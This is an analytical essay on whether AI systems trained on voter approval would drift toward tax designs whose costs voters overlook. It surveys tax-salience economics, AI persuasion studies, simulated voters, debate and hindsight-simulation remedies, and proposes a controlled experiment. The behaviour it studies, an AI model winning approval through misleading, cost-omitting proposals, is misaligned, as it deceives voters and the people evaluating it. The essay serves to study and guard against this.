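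False claims don't necessarily persuade better than true ones. A model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes may run out of accurate ones, and people may be responding to the quantity. Either explanation would be a problem when voters are judging a tax proposal. A model could fill a conversation with facts about waiting times, staff numbers and distances to the nearest clinic, and voters might feel well informed without hearing about the tax's effect on shop prices. Some of the persuasive effect could last until polling day, since 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

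Voters may be less receptive outside an experiment that pays them to take part. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 1,800 people in each of the United States and Britain. Participants considered campaign contact less acceptable if it came from a chatbot instead of a person, and also if its stated purpose was to persuade instead of to inform. The first reaction could limit a system that must disclose it is an AI. The second would favour a leaflet like B, which looks like plain information.

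These training experiments mostly used models with 27 billion parameters or fewer, and even the largest systems in the persuasion study date from early 2025 or before. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. They might be better at finding a misleading description, but also at following an instruction to include the cost, so the rates in these studies are a poor guide to how current systems would behave.

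### Whether simulated voters overlook what people overlook

Much of this evidence relies on language models to simulate the audience, and a developer who wanted to train a tax-writing system cheaply would probably do the same. Democratic AI fitted its simulated players to recorded games. El and Zou instead simulated voters by giving a general-purpose model a paragraph of instructions, without fitting it to real votes.

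People overlook taxes partly because attention takes effort. A language model processes every word of a leaflet and can add up a hundred small charges, which most people would find tedious. Its training data probably also included textbooks explaining that buyers may end up paying a tax on sellers. The model could therefore easily identify costs that most voters would miss.

Language models, however, learn from text written by people who make these mistakes, and a model told to play an ordinary voter may reproduce them. El and Zou cite a study of 70 American survey experiments in which GPT-4's predictions of 476 effects correlated at 0.85 with the real results. But predicting the average response of a population is a different task from voting as one member of it. Survey experiments also put the relevant information into words, whereas a tax hidden in prices works largely because people fail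 to notice it when they shop, which a simulated voter has never done.

Training on simulated voters could hide the problem if they notice more than real people do. Suppose a model starts by proposing the direct and hidden taxes from the earlier example equally often, and a developer trains it on fully attentive simulated voters at k = 2. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, hidden taxes would fall to about 5% of its proposals, and the developer might conclude that approval training favours visible taxes. If the developer then trained it further on real people's votes, at k = 4, that share would rise to 95%.

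Simulated voters could also introduce mistakes of their own. El and Zou suggest that these voters may prefer text that resembles their own style, so a tax could win because its leaflet reads like GPT-4o-mini's writing. A simulated voter might also take the phrase "a charge on wholesalers" more literally than a person who has seen shop prices rise after earlier charges.

To test whether simulated voters share people's fiscal illusions, a developer could give them choices that economists have already given to people. Students in Sausgruber and Tyran's experiment accepted a tax that left them worse off far more often when it was collected from sellers than when it was collected from buyers. Simulated voters who showed no such gap would be poor substitutes for those students. The developer would need to change the goods, numbers and wording, because a language model may have been trained on the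 original study and could reproduce its result without sharing the illusion.

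## When a low-visibility tax misleads and when it does not

A developer cannot conclude that training went wrong just because a model repeatedly proposes low-visibility taxes. Economists have a serious argument for such taxes, and a planner rewarded only for people's welfare might choose them too.

### Why a quiet tax can waste less

Taxes do harm beyond the money they take when people change their behaviour to avoid paying. Suppose a household buys 100 café meals a year at £10 each, which is what they cost to provide, and would buy ten fewer for every £1 added to the price. The government then adds a £2 tax at the till. If the household takes the whole tax into account, it buys 80 meals and pays £160 in tax. It also gives up 20 meals that it valued, on average, at £1 more than they cost. It therefore loses £20 of enjoyment that nobody else receives, which economists call deadweight loss.

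With an attention weight of 0.5, the household behaves as if the tax were £1. It buys 90 meals, pays £180 in tax and gives up only ten meals, which are worth on average 50p more to it than they cost. The deadweight loss falls from £20 to £5. This loss grows with the square of the number of meals given up, so halving that number cuts the loss to a quarter. If the household ignored the tax completely, the tax would raise £200 and cause no deadweight loss.

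Galle, in *Hidden Taxes* (2009), suggests that such taxes might let a government redistribute more money to the poor without doing more damage to the economy. This possibility follows from the work of Finkelstein and of Chetty and colleagues. The household pays £12 each for ten extra meals that it values at about £11.50 each, so it is £5 worse off than if it had noticed the whole tax. But the government collects £20 more, which leaves a net gain of £15 if it spends the money well. Galle's argument therefore assumes a "benevolent government", whose taxes and spending make people better off.

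The argument doesn't carry over to taxes meant to change behaviour. Galle wants taxes on cigarettes and carbon to be as visible as possible, but Gamage and Shanske (2011), in *Three Essays On Tax Salience*, think a government could make a pollution tax less visible and raise its rate. If people notice only half of the tax, doubling the rate would deter them as much as a fully visible tax at the original rate.

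### The costs of not noticing

People still have to pay a tax that they overlook. Suppose a household has £9,000 for a car and a year's food. It buys a £5,000 car and then receives a £600 registration tax bill. If it had expected the bill, it would have chosen a car that cost £600 less, and would have minded having the cheaper car as much as losing £650. Instead, it has to take the £600 out of its food budget, which hurts as much as losing £1,500. Overlooking the tax has left the household worse off by the equivalent of £850, even though it bought the same car it would have bought without any tax.

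A researcher who looked only at car sales would miss this loss. Chetty's *The Simple Economics of Salience and Taxation* (2009) shows that a tax can cause deadweight loss without changing demand for the taxed good. It also shows that when shoppers are inattentive, the split of the tax burden depends on whether the tax is levied on buyers or sellers. When shoppers overlook a tax at the till, sellers have less reason to lower their prices, so shoppers bear more of the tax than if the shelf price had included it.

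Gamage and Shanske expect these budget losses to be small for taxes on things people buy regularly. A shopper will learn how much money she usually has left at the end of the month, and can cut back on luxuries, long before she works out which tax is responsible. They make exceptions for occasional purchases, such as the car, by people who can't easily borrow, and for taxes that fall due long after the decision. They acknowledge that all this rests on their intuitions about how people learn.

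Uneven attention adds to the waste, as Taubinsky and Rees-Jones show. If one café customer notices all of the £2 tax and another notices none, their deadweight losses are £20 and zero, or £10 on average. If both noticed half, the average would be £5. Attention that rises with the tax rate also adds to the waste. In their shopping experiment, people facing triple the usual tax behaved as if it had grown about sixfold, because they also noticed more of it. The waste would then grow more than thirtyfold under the square rule, instead of ninefold.

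Galle doubts that low-visibility taxes could raise large sums, because nobody is sure why people overlook them. If people ignore a tax because working it out isn't worth the trouble, they will stop ignoring it once it becomes large. If they overlook it because they can't do the calculation, even a large tax may go unnoticed, but poorer people will probably bear more of it. The efficiency argument is therefore most convincing for small taxes on everyday purchases.

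### Quiet in the shop and plain at the ballot

The efficiency argument is about shoppers, so it gives a government no reason to hide a tax from voters. Finkelstein distinguished a tax's visibility when people buy from its visibility when they vote, and Gamage and Shanske call these market salience and political salience. They expect the two to move in opposite directions more often than together, though they describe the evidence on voters as tentative.

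| Tax | Market salience | Political salience |
|---|---|---|
| Sales tax added at the till | Low: shoppers choose by the shelf price | Probably high: each receipt is a reminder |
| Value-added tax (VAT) included in the shelf price | High: shoppers respond to the full price | Probably low: voters can't see which part is tax |
| Electronic road toll | Low | Low, judging by Finkelstein's election-year results |

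A government can also collect a tax quietly after telling voters plainly what it will cost. Shanske (2021), in *Prudence and the Use and Abuse of the New Learning About Salience*, gives the example of Californian school bonds. When a school district wants to issue bonds repaid from property tax, the ballot must state what the money is for, in no more than 75 words, and what the bonds will cost per $100,000 of a property's assessed value. Voters also receive an impartial summary and arguments from both sides. If they approve the bonds, a county official adjusts everybody's property tax for decades to meet the repayments, without another vote.

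But if the total value of property in the district falls, the official has to raise the tax rate, so a homeowner may pay more than the ballot led her to expect. People who move to the district later never voted on the bonds.

Shanske thinks that deciding how much to tell voters takes prudence, in Aristotle's sense of good practical judgement, and that no fixed rule can settle it. In Shanske's view, ballot designers should give voters what they need to decide for themselves, including facts that might lead them to a decision the designers dislike. Shanske also thinks there should be a strong reason for collecting a tax quietly, other than to hide it. California's automatic adjustments have such a reason, because they guarantee that lenders will be repaid.

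That second condition is hard to apply to a language model, which can write a plausible reason for almost any tax design. It is easier to check what voters would have done with better information.

### Taxes that people overestimate

Making a tax more visible doesn't always make people better informed. Americans fill in an income tax return every year, yet many greatly overestimate what they pay. Ballard and Gupta (2018), in *Perceptions and Realities of Average Tax Rates in the Federal Income Tax*, used a 2013 telephone survey that asked 978 Michigan adults what percentage of their household's income went to federal income tax. Of the 748 who gave a figure, about 85% guessed too high. Their average answer was 25.5%, while Ballard and Gupta estimated the true average at 13.9%.

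A few respondents said they paid 100%, but even after excluding everyone who answered 50% or more, the average overestimate was 8.4 percentage points. Some people may have included payroll or state taxes. Ballard and Gupta recalculated the true rates on that assumption and several others, and the average respondent still guessed too high each time. Gideon (2017) used a 2011 survey and also found that Americans overestimated their average income tax rate. Some American surveys from the 1960s found the opposite, so overestimation may not be a permanent feature of the tax.

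Most people in Michigan overestimated a withheld tax, which complicates the usual view that withholding leads people to underestimate what they pay. Ballard and Gupta suggest that some may have remembered the amount withheld but forgotten their refund.

Mistakes like these could make voters reject a tax that they would accept if they understood it. Ballard said in MSUToday (2018) that support for tax cuts may rest partly on "inaccurate perceptions of the tax system". The survey can't establish this. Respondents who thought households like theirs paid too much, or that the government spent the money badly, did overestimate by more, but they may have guessed high because they resented taxes. Ballard and Gupta also cite research by the economist Joel Slemrod, who found that about half of Americans apparently thought most families had to pay the estate tax, and that such misconceptions explained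 some of the support for abolishing it. In 2015, about two in every thousand people who died left an estate that owed the tax.

Overestimating a tax can also lead people to work less. In *Tax Misperceptions and Labor Supply* (2026), Dur, Harms and Non asked roughly 1,900 people in the Netherlands how much they would keep from an extra €100 of monthly pay, after tax and any loss of benefits. People earning less than €2,000 a month overestimated the share they would lose by 28 percentage points on average. The researchers told a random group of respondents roughly how much people at different incomes keep. Two months later, those in this group who had overestimated their losses were working about 1.5 hours a week more than similar people who had not been told. Across all incomes, overestimates and underestimates were about equally common, so a developer can't assume that voters who misjudge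 a tax always underestimate it.

### Comparing approval with informed approval

A test for misleading designs should therefore not penalise a tax merely for being hard to notice. The test can instead compare a proposal's approval with the support it would have among informed people. The more approval exceeds that support, the more the design misleads. To apply the test, a developer would need to estimate informed support for the same proposal, with the tax collected in the same way.

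Suppose the clinics were worth £350 a year to each household and still cost £300. The table uses the choice rule from Lang and colleagues' model, with β at 0.01, and assumes informed voters would not mind how they paid. These voters would see a gain of £50, and 62% would vote yes.

| | January bill | Charge on wholesalers, nearly all noticed | Charge on wholesalers, half noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
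| Cost that voters expect | £400 | £280 | £150 |
| Perceived value | −£50 | +£70 | +£200 |
| Approval | 38% | 67% | 88% |
| Informed approval | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Difference | −24 points | +5 points | +26 points |

Voters here overestimate the January bill, perhaps because a single large payment alarms them, and reject clinics they would have wanted had they known the true cost. If they notice nearly all of the charge on wholesalers, they underestimate the cost slightly, but their vote is much closer to an informed one than it is with the bill. If they notice only half, the charge misleads them about as badly as the bill does.

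Like Mill's wine drinker, real voters might prefer one way of paying even when they know the cost. The test allows for this, because informed approval would then differ between the two designs. A developer would also need to look at groups of voters separately, because opposite mistakes can cancel out in the total. If a tenth of voters supported the clinics by mistake and another tenth opposed them by mistake, approval would equal informed approval even though a fifth of voters were mistaken.

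### Four designs under the test

Withholding tax from wages spreads it over the year, which helps people who would struggle to save for one large bill. Shanske asks why citizens shouldn't be able to collectively choose automatic payment for their property tax, when each of them can choose it for an internet connection. Withholding misleads only if voters would turn against a tax increase after learning its annual cost. The Michigan survey doesn't show how large an increase must be for people to notice it, so a developer would have to test the specific increase being proposed.

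When VAT is included in the price, a shopper knows enough to decide whether to buy. As a voter, she may not know how much of her yearly spending is tax. Even knowing the rate can lead her to overestimate the tax. VAT at 20% makes up £2 of a £12 price, but taking 20% of £12 gives £2.40. She may also be wrong about who bears the tax. *Policy misperceptions, information, and the demand for redistributive tax reform* (Ardanaz, Hübscher and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 12,000 people in eight Latin American countries, in which researchers told some respondents that VAT is regressive, meaning that it takes a larger share of income from the poor. The paper concludes that misperceptions about who bears existing taxes help explain why people don't support reforms that would benefit them. A ballot that stated the yearly cost to households at several incomes could correct mistakes about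 both the amount of tax and who bears it, while leaving the tax in the price.

A voter who supports a tariff because she thinks foreign companies will pay it might change her mind if she learned how much of the cost Americans bear, but one who accepts higher prices to protect a local factory would not. The tariff misleads only to the extent that its support depends on voters like the first. The full cost also includes any price increases on domestic goods that compete with imports, although those increases bring the government no revenue.

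When a government makes **an unfunded pension promise**, it hasn't yet chosen the tax that will pay for it, so no payslip or price label can show that tax. To be informed, voters would need an estimate of the eventual bill, its value today and the estimate's margin of error. If they would then withdraw their support, the promise misleads. In Glaeser and Ponzetto's model, taxpayers already guess the promises correctly, so telling them the figure would change no votes, yet politicians still have too little reason to offer a cheaper promise. The test misses this problem because it can't assess a better proposal that nobody made.

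Informed approval also doesn't guarantee fairness to people who can't vote. Today's voters may approve the pensions because they know their children will pay for them. Gamage and Shanske point out that passing on a cost can be reasonable when later generations also benefit, as they would from a school building.

### Where the test is weak

Gamage and Shanske would deny that anybody can say how visible a tax ought to be. People usually judge their taxes by subtracting them from their pre-tax income, but that income depends on courts, roads and schools that taxes pay for, and philosophers disagree about what anybody would have had, or deserved, without them. There is also no obvious point at which voters have thought about their taxes enough. Gamage and Shanske imagine making people recite their tax bills for hours a day, with "tax salience police" to test them. They oppose truly secret taxes,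 but otherwise see no democratic reason to prefer more visible taxes or less visible ones.

The informed approval test avoids part of this objection because it deals with one change at a time. A voter can understand that the clinics would leave her with £300 less to spend next year even if she doesn't know what she would earn in a world without government. The test requires her to know the cost when she votes, not to think about taxes constantly.

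Gamage and Shanske argue that telling voters only about a tax's costs could leave them further from an informed decision, since many public services, such as food inspection, go unnoticed until they fail. According to Common Dreams' *Americans More Supportive of Higher Taxes*, Japanese researchers found that Americans became more supportive of taxation after learning about the benefits of public goods. A developer could therefore raise or lower the measured informed approval of a tax by choosing which facts to include.

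The wording matters too, since people want different taxes when they think in percentages instead of dollars. Shanske suggests that most people hold several commitments that partly conflict, such as rewarding effort and reducing inequality, and that small differences in presentation affect which one they emphasize. If so, informed approval may be a range. Suppose a proposal wins 70% of the vote, but only 48% of people who read a full account in dollars support it, as do 56% of those who read one in percentages. The design then misleads by at least 14 points, whichever account is better. If the proposal had won 53%, the test could not have shown whether the design misled anyone.

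The effects of information may not last. Fang and Innocenti (2024, *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*) showed Americans videos that explained a carbon tax with equal rebates, corrected mistaken ideas about other people's attitudes to climate action, or did both. Support rose at first, but the gain had faded several months later. The first answers would be the better measure of informed approval if people had since forgotten the explanation, but the later answers would be better if people had changed their minds after thinking it over or hearing objections.

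People can also read a fact without believing it, as the French survey on the carbon rebate showed. A developer who only showed people the figures and counted their votes would also be measuring how much they trusted the source.

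## Ways to keep hidden costs from winning approval

### One sentence on the ballot

In 2019, Texas ordered school districts to add the words "THIS IS A PROPERTY TAX INCREASE" to the ballot for every bond. Other local bonds didn't have to carry the sentence, so they make a useful comparison. Heller and Lyon (2026), in *Property Tax Salience and Public Good Investment*, estimate that the sentence lowered the passage rate of school bonds by 9.1 percentage points, from about 76%, and the average vote in favour by 7.5 points. The effect lasted for at least five years. It came entirely from November elections, when the passage rate fell by 22.8 points. Voters at other times of year tend to be older and better informed, and state law shields homeowners over 65 from the increases.

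A fall in support doesn't show that voters became better informed, so Heller and Lyon also showed Texas adults a hypothetical school bond with one of four endings. One didn't mention property tax, one used the required sentence, and two added a figure to that sentence, either $1.10 or $110 a year for a $100,000 home. Compared with the ending that didn't mention property tax, the required sentence cut support by 12.0 points on its own and by 18.4 points with the $110 figure. With the $1.10 figure, it cut support by only 1.6 points, which could easily be chance.

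If we treat support among people who saw the figure as informed approval, we can work out how far the other two ballots misled people.

| Ballot text | Tax is $110 a year | Tax is $1.10 a year |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of property tax | Support 18 points too high | Support 2 points too high |
| Required sentence only | Support 6 points too high | Support 10 points too low |

Without a dollar figure, the sentence corrects most of the mistake people make about an expensive bond but creates a new mistake about a cheap one. Heller and Lyon calculate that people reacted to the sentence roughly as they would to a stated increase of $68 a year. A model trained on votes with only this sentence attached would learn to avoid small, worthwhile property taxes, so a developer should also include the dollar figure.

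Stating a cost, even as a figure, may shift people's attention as well as inform them. Neither the bare sentence nor the large figure much changed what people expected the bond to add to their housing costs. But the bare sentence made them 16 points more likely to say they had thought about property taxes, and 12 points less likely to say they had thought about the condition of school buildings. Some of the lost support may therefore have come from this shift.

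### Whose figures to show

An itemized account of the clinics would need to show more than the average cost. For example, the charge on wholesalers might cost £200 a year for a household with an income of £15,000, £300 for one with £30,000 and £400 for one with £80,000. The average is still £300, but the poorest household loses 1.3% of its income and the richest 0.5%. A distribution table shows these differences. It should also show what each household gets, since people who see only the costs can overlook the benefits. UCLA Anderson Review describes a field experiment in Dallas County, Texas, which suggests that people are more willing to pay a tax if they see a direct personal benefit from the service it funds.

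If the model that proposes the tax also estimates its cost, training will reward low estimates. An independent budget office could supply the figures instead, as the Congressional Budget Office does for bills before the US Congress. But an estimate of the revenue from a charge on wholesalers doesn't show which households would become poorer, so the developer would have to ask for that separately. A model that tries thousands of proposals will also tend to find the ones whose costs the office underestimates.

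An accurate cost figure can still mislead people if it is measured against the wrong baseline. Since 2019, Texas has required counties to give each property owner a tax notice online. Varghese and Rabb's *How Tax Rate Notices Can Better Serve Texas Taxpayers* describes a real house whose tax was due to rise by $318.06, although the required notice showed a rise of only $48.09. The notice compared the proposed tax with what the owner would pay if the county raised no extra revenue, which was already well above last year's bill. In experiments with 767 Texas home and business owners, people understood a simpler notice better when it compared the proposed tax with last year's. Those who saw the larger increase were also more than twice as likely to send officials their views.

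### Truth-in-taxation laws

A property tax bill can rise without anybody proposing an increase. If a council keeps its rate at 0.1% while a house's value rises from $400,000 to $500,000, the bill goes from $400 to $500. Under Utah's 1985 "truth in taxation" law, the rate falls automatically as property values rise, so the council collects about the same total as the year before. A council that wants more has to propose an increase openly and let the public comment.

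The Utah Legislature's *To Truth or Not to Truth* calculates that Utah's property taxes would have been $2.3 billion higher in 2024 without this rule. The calculation starts from 2014 and assumes that no council would have cut its rate voluntarily, so it probably overstates the effect. The Kem C. Gardner Policy Institute (2026) reports that average rates have fallen by about 42.7% since 1994, but the formula would produce most of that drop as property values rose, whether or not the public hearings discouraged increases.

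Independent research is less favourable. Cornia and Walters (2006), in *Full Disclosure*, found that tax rates in five Utah metropolitan areas did not keep pace with rapidly rising house values. But when they followed all 29 Utah counties over 32 years, they found only limited evidence that the law had restrained property tax growth, and stronger evidence that it had made officials' property valuations more uniform.

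Kansas has a similar law. According to The Sentinel (2026), which supports it, the number of counties that kept their annual increase below 3% rose from an average of 45 before the law to 55 afterwards. It's hard to know how much of that change the law caused without a comparison to similar places that had no such law.

These laws limit the total a council collects, so one homeowner's bill can still rise if her house gains value faster than her neighbours' houses. A voter would therefore still need a figure for her own bill.

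### Tax receipts

In 2014, the British tax authority, HMRC, began sending income taxpayers a yearly letter showing how the government had spent their tax. Lucy Barnes and three colleagues surveyed a national panel before and after one of these mailings. They encouraged a random half of the panel to look out for the letter and read it, then asked everyone how much the government spent in four areas. They report in Good Authority's *What do your taxes pay for?* that people told to watch for the letter gave 1.2 correct answers on average, compared with 1.1 for everyone else. Their political attitudes didn't shift.

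That is a small gain from a letter sent to more than 20 million households, but both groups received the letter, so the comparison measures only the effect of the encouragement. Interviews for HMRC's *Qualitative research to understand recall engagement and use of the ATS* suggest that the gain was small partly because people seldom used the summary again after it arrived, and often filed or recycled it.

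The categories in a receipt can also influence people who do read it. The official letter put public-sector pensions and long-term social care under "welfare", which made welfare the largest item. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research institute, published a version that split this item into four parts. In an experiment with 1,932 people, Stanley and Hartman (2018), in *Tax Preferences, Fiscal Transparency, and the Meaning of Welfare*, estimate that participants had a 29% chance of agreeing with how the government spent their tax with the official version and a 35% chance with the alternative, although both described the same spending. A model that could choose the categories could also win approval this way, without stating anything false.

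A receipt can also show the taxes people pay. The economist Kaetana Numa took a sample of British employees and gave a random half of them a personal estimate of all the major taxes they paid, including VAT and the national insurance paid by employers, and what the money funded. According to Economist Writing Every Day's *Fiscal Illusion*, 61% of those who saw their estimate wanted taxes cut, compared with 50% of those who did not. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours smaller government, reports that seeing the estimate also made people 20% less likely to want higher public spending.

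Numa concludes that taxpayers underestimate both their taxes and the cost of public services. That may well be right, but a fall in support doesn't prove it. In Texas, the reminder about property tax lowered support but didn't much change what people expected to pay. A developer should therefore ask people what they expect a measure to cost them, as well as how they would vote.

Numa's treatment changed opinions much more than the British letters did. People saw it during the survey, and it covered taxes that the letters leave out, so timing and content may both matter. Timing is easier to control in approval training, because the developer can show evaluators the account as they make their choice.

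### Warning people about persuasion

A simpler remedy is to warn people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked about politics with a language model instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that such models can have motives beyond accuracy and may present information selectively. Across two experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. It did not significantly reduce their general trust in AI.

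The reduction was about two points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the model would argue for made no clear difference beyond the general warning. The models usually argued against a person's starting view, and some people with extreme views would have moved towards the middle without being persuaded. The warning may therefore have blocked more than half of the actual persuasion.

People who get the warning still don't know the hidden cost of a tax, though. The warning may also make them discount an honest explanation, such as one of how they would gain from a carbon rebate. Orchinik and Rand say that researchers still need to find ways to make people more discerning and not just more sceptical.

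A warning could also slow a model's drift towards misleading leaflets without stopping it. In the earlier example, the misleading leaflet B had a reward 1.5 higher than the honest leaflet A. If a warning halved that difference, a model that began by writing leaflets like B 20% of the time would write them 53% of the time at a training pressure of k = 2, instead of 83%. At k = 4, it would reach 83% even with the warning.

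### Judging a measure by its consequences

Developers could wait to ask for approval until people know how a measure turned out. In *RLHS*, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tested a quicker version, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A simulated customer asks a shopping assistant for advice and decides what to buy. A second language model simulates what happens next. For example, the customer might buy a television and find that it lacks the resolution they needed. A simulated evaluator rates the assistant only after this outcome has been simulated.

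The researchers trained one assistant this way and another on ratings given before the outcome was known. They then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other. They scored true value as 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product, less than 1 for a more expensive suitable one, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for an unsuitable one.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
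|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally happy with both assistants before they learned the outcome, so a developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have missed the difference. The benefit also extended beyond shopping, the only subject on which the assistants were trained. On a set of tests for invented facts, the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after hindsight training and fell to 0.43 after ordinary training.

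A shopper can check whether a television has the right resolution, but experience may never correct a voter's mistake about a tax included in prices. A simulated future could correct it better than living through the real one, provided that the simulation included a statement such as "You paid £300 more in shops this year because of the charge." If it described only what she would notice, such as slightly more expensive groceries, it would leave her mistake uncorrected.

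The simulator also has to be right about who bears the charge. A model that writes its own simulated future could win approval by making that future too optimistic. Liang and colleagues guard against this by keeping the assistant's advice to the customer out of the simulator's instructions. The simulator may still make mistakes, but that advice can't influence them, so exaggerating wouldn't win the assistant more approval.

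This protection is weaker for a model that designs taxes. The simulator has to see a tax to predict its consequences, so the model can influence the prediction through the tax's design. If the simulator wrongly predicts that wholesalers will absorb most charges, training will favour charges on wholesalers, even if the simulator never sees the leaflet. A developer could use a separate simulator, check it against taxes whose effects economists have measured, and replace it during training. The researchers also acknowledge that simpler simulations may not capture long chains of cause and effect, which taxes and pensions often involve.

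### Correcting for what voters miss

A developer could change how training interprets votes instead of changing what voters see. Lang and colleagues consider what a developer could learn by modelling the evaluator's beliefs about what she can't see.

Suppose a voter reads about the charge on wholesalers and thinks it equally likely to cost her household nothing or £120. She values the clinics at £100, so their net value to her is £100 if the charge costs her nothing and −£20 if it costs her £120. Her perceived value is the average, £40. Standard training would credit the charge with £40 even if it always costs her £120.

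A developer who knows that she considers the two outcomes equally likely can infer from her votes that their values average £40. But the values could be, for example, £100 and −£20, £60 and £20, or £40 and £40. In the last case, she wouldn't mind paying £120 at all. The developer can't tell which pair is correct from votes on the charge alone.

Another vote might, such as one on clinics paid for by a foreign donor. She would know that these clinics cost her nothing, and her vote would show that she values free clinics at £100. The developer could then calculate that the other outcome is worth 2 × £40 − £100 = −£20 to her. Training would now favour the direct tax in the earlier example, which was worth £10 to her.

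Lang and colleagues prove the general version of this. If the developer knows the evaluator's beliefs, the evaluator's choices determine her true values up to a constant and a set of alternatives called the ambiguity. The constant doesn't affect which proposal is best. The ambiguity sometimes disappears, as it did once the donor's offer was included, but in other realistic cases it remains and can be large enough for a model to fit every vote perfectly and still choose very badly.

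The hardest part is knowing what voters believe. If the developer thought the voter saw only a one-in-four chance of paying nothing, the same votes would imply that the £120 outcome was worth £20 to her, and the hidden tax would still beat the direct one. Lang and colleagues prove a result that gives some protection against mistakes in the assumed beliefs, and a correction improved performance in their small experiments. But they also give an example in which no model of the evaluator leads ordinary RLHF to a good outcome.

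Voters differ in how much of a tax they notice, and they may notice more as the rate rises. A developer would need to remeasure how much voters notice whenever the model began proposing unfamiliar taxes.

### A second model that looks for costs

A developer might train a second model, a critic, to find costs that the first model left out. For leaflet B, the critic could add that higher shop prices would cost an average household about £300 a year. Voters would then see the proposal and the criticism together, so the first model would gain less approval by leaving out the cost.

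If the developer rewards the critic for turning voters against a proposal, it will learn to exaggerate. Attaching the words "THIS IS A PROPERTY TAX INCREASE" to a bond that costs a homeowner $1.10 would bring a high reward, because the sentence cuts support by far more than the true figure does. It would be safer to reward the critic only for finding omitted costs that an independent estimate confirms, and to penalize it for false alarms. The critic's accuracy would then depend on the quality of that estimate.

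Another approach is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. When other language models were the judges, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

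The benefit of debate is less certain when the judge already has the same information as the debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) compared debate with letting the judge, also a language model, answer such questions alone, and found mixed results.

Both findings apply to taxes. A voter who hasn't seen the revenue estimate lacks information that a debate could bring out. But if she has the estimate and misunderstands who bears the charge, no quotation will settle the matter as clearly as a passage from a story settles a question about that story. In Sausgruber and Tyran's experiment, discussion did not improve the first vote, even though every group saw a correct argument. The debate experiments did not test tax proposals, so a developer would need to check whether debates make people's cost estimates more accurate.

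The critic may also have less information than the model it checks. Lang and colleagues point to research on "eliciting latent knowledge", which aims to extract the information an AI system has about a situation that people can't observe. They describe this as an unsolved problem.

### Rewarding something besides votes

Developers could keep the votes and add an estimate of true value to the reward. In the first tax example, the hidden tax had a perceived value of £40 and a true value of −£20, while the direct tax had a perceived and true value of £10. If the reward gives weight w to the estimate of true value and the rest to perceived value, the hidden tax scores 40 − 60w and the direct tax scores 10. The direct tax therefore scores higher when w is above one half.

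That assumes an accurate estimate. If the welfare measure missed £20 of the hidden cost, the hidden tax would score 40 − 40w, and the direct tax would win only if w were above three quarters. A measure that counted only half the cost, as voters do, would not help at any weight. A developer also has to keep the measure separate from people's satisfaction with their taxes, or the reward will count their underestimate of the cost twice.

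A limit on unfunded cost is simpler. The developer could reject any proposal that doesn't raise enough money to cover its full cost, including the present value of later payments. This would rule out the £100 cheque on credit and many pension promises. It wouldn't stop the charge on wholesalers, which pays for the clinics in full. A model that could no longer propose borrowing might propose hidden taxes instead, so the developer would need to watch for that shift.

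Someone also has to choose the weight or the limit, and the choice is political. A high weight on welfare lets the people who define welfare overrule voters, even when voters understand a proposal and dislike it. A developer has no particular right to make that choice for a country. An elected legislature might set the weight in public before anyone sees the proposals, which would at least prevent officials from adjusting it to favour a particular tax. Voters could also choose it, but they might not realize how much their own mistakes would influence the proposals if the weight on welfare were small.

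Training on informed approval avoids some of this difficulty, because people still decide what they value. The developer would show a smaller panel the full account and reward the model for the panel's votes. That would cost more per vote, and the model could still learn to exploit whatever the account left out.

### A direct test

Researchers could test the central hypothesis with a designer that chooses between two taxes. In a laboratory market, each player buys the same number of goods in each of ten rounds, and the group must pay for a shared project. The designer can collect 20 points from each player either through a fee shown on its own line on the screen or through slightly higher prices. Each player's final score is the same under either tax.

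Fixing the number of goods removes the efficiency argument that might otherwise give the designer a good reason to prefer the hidden tax. Unlike in Democratic AI, the researchers would vary how much of the cost the screen shows.

The designer would begin by proposing each tax half the time. Players would vote between pairs of proposals, and the researchers would train the designer on the votes. At regular points during training, they would count how often it proposed the hidden tax. If the hidden tax won 60% of votes, Shapira and colleagues' formula predicts that the designer would propose it 69% of the time at k = 2 and 84% at k = 4.

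A separate random group would see the full cost of both taxes before voting. Since the costs are identical, these voters should split about evenly, unless they prefer one way of paying. The difference between the two groups' votes would measure the illusion. The researchers would need about 2,200 independent votes to have an 80% chance of detecting a small preference, such as 53% to 47%. They would need far fewer to detect an effect as large as the one in Innsbruck.

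Several controls would help to rule out other explanations:

- One designer would train on pairs in which both taxes had their own line on the screen. Any drift there would come from something other than visibility.
- Another would train on votes from the informed group. If hidden costs drive the drift, it should largely disappear.
- The researchers would swap the order, names and colours of the taxes at random, and repeat the training several times from different starting points.
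- They would test each trained designer on new voters and new goods, in case it had learned a quirk of the original group.
- Some groups would vote from a description, and others after playing under both taxes, to see whether experience removes the preference.

The researchers should write down before the experiment which results would count against the hypothesis.

| Result | What it would suggest |
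|---|---|
| Ordinary voters don't prefer the hidden tax | The illusion is missing in this setting, so the experiment can't test whether training exploits it |
| Ordinary voters prefer the hidden tax, but the designer doesn't propose it more often | Evidence against the hypothesis, if the designer can learn an equally strong preference of another kind |
| The designer drifts just as far when both taxes are visible | The drift has some other cause |
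| Informed voters prefer the hidden tax just as much | People like paying that way, so the drift isn't fiscal illusion |
| The drift reverses once voters have lived under both taxes | Training exploits the illusion only until experience corrects it |
| The designer drifts only with ordinary voters and hidden costs | Evidence for the hypothesis |

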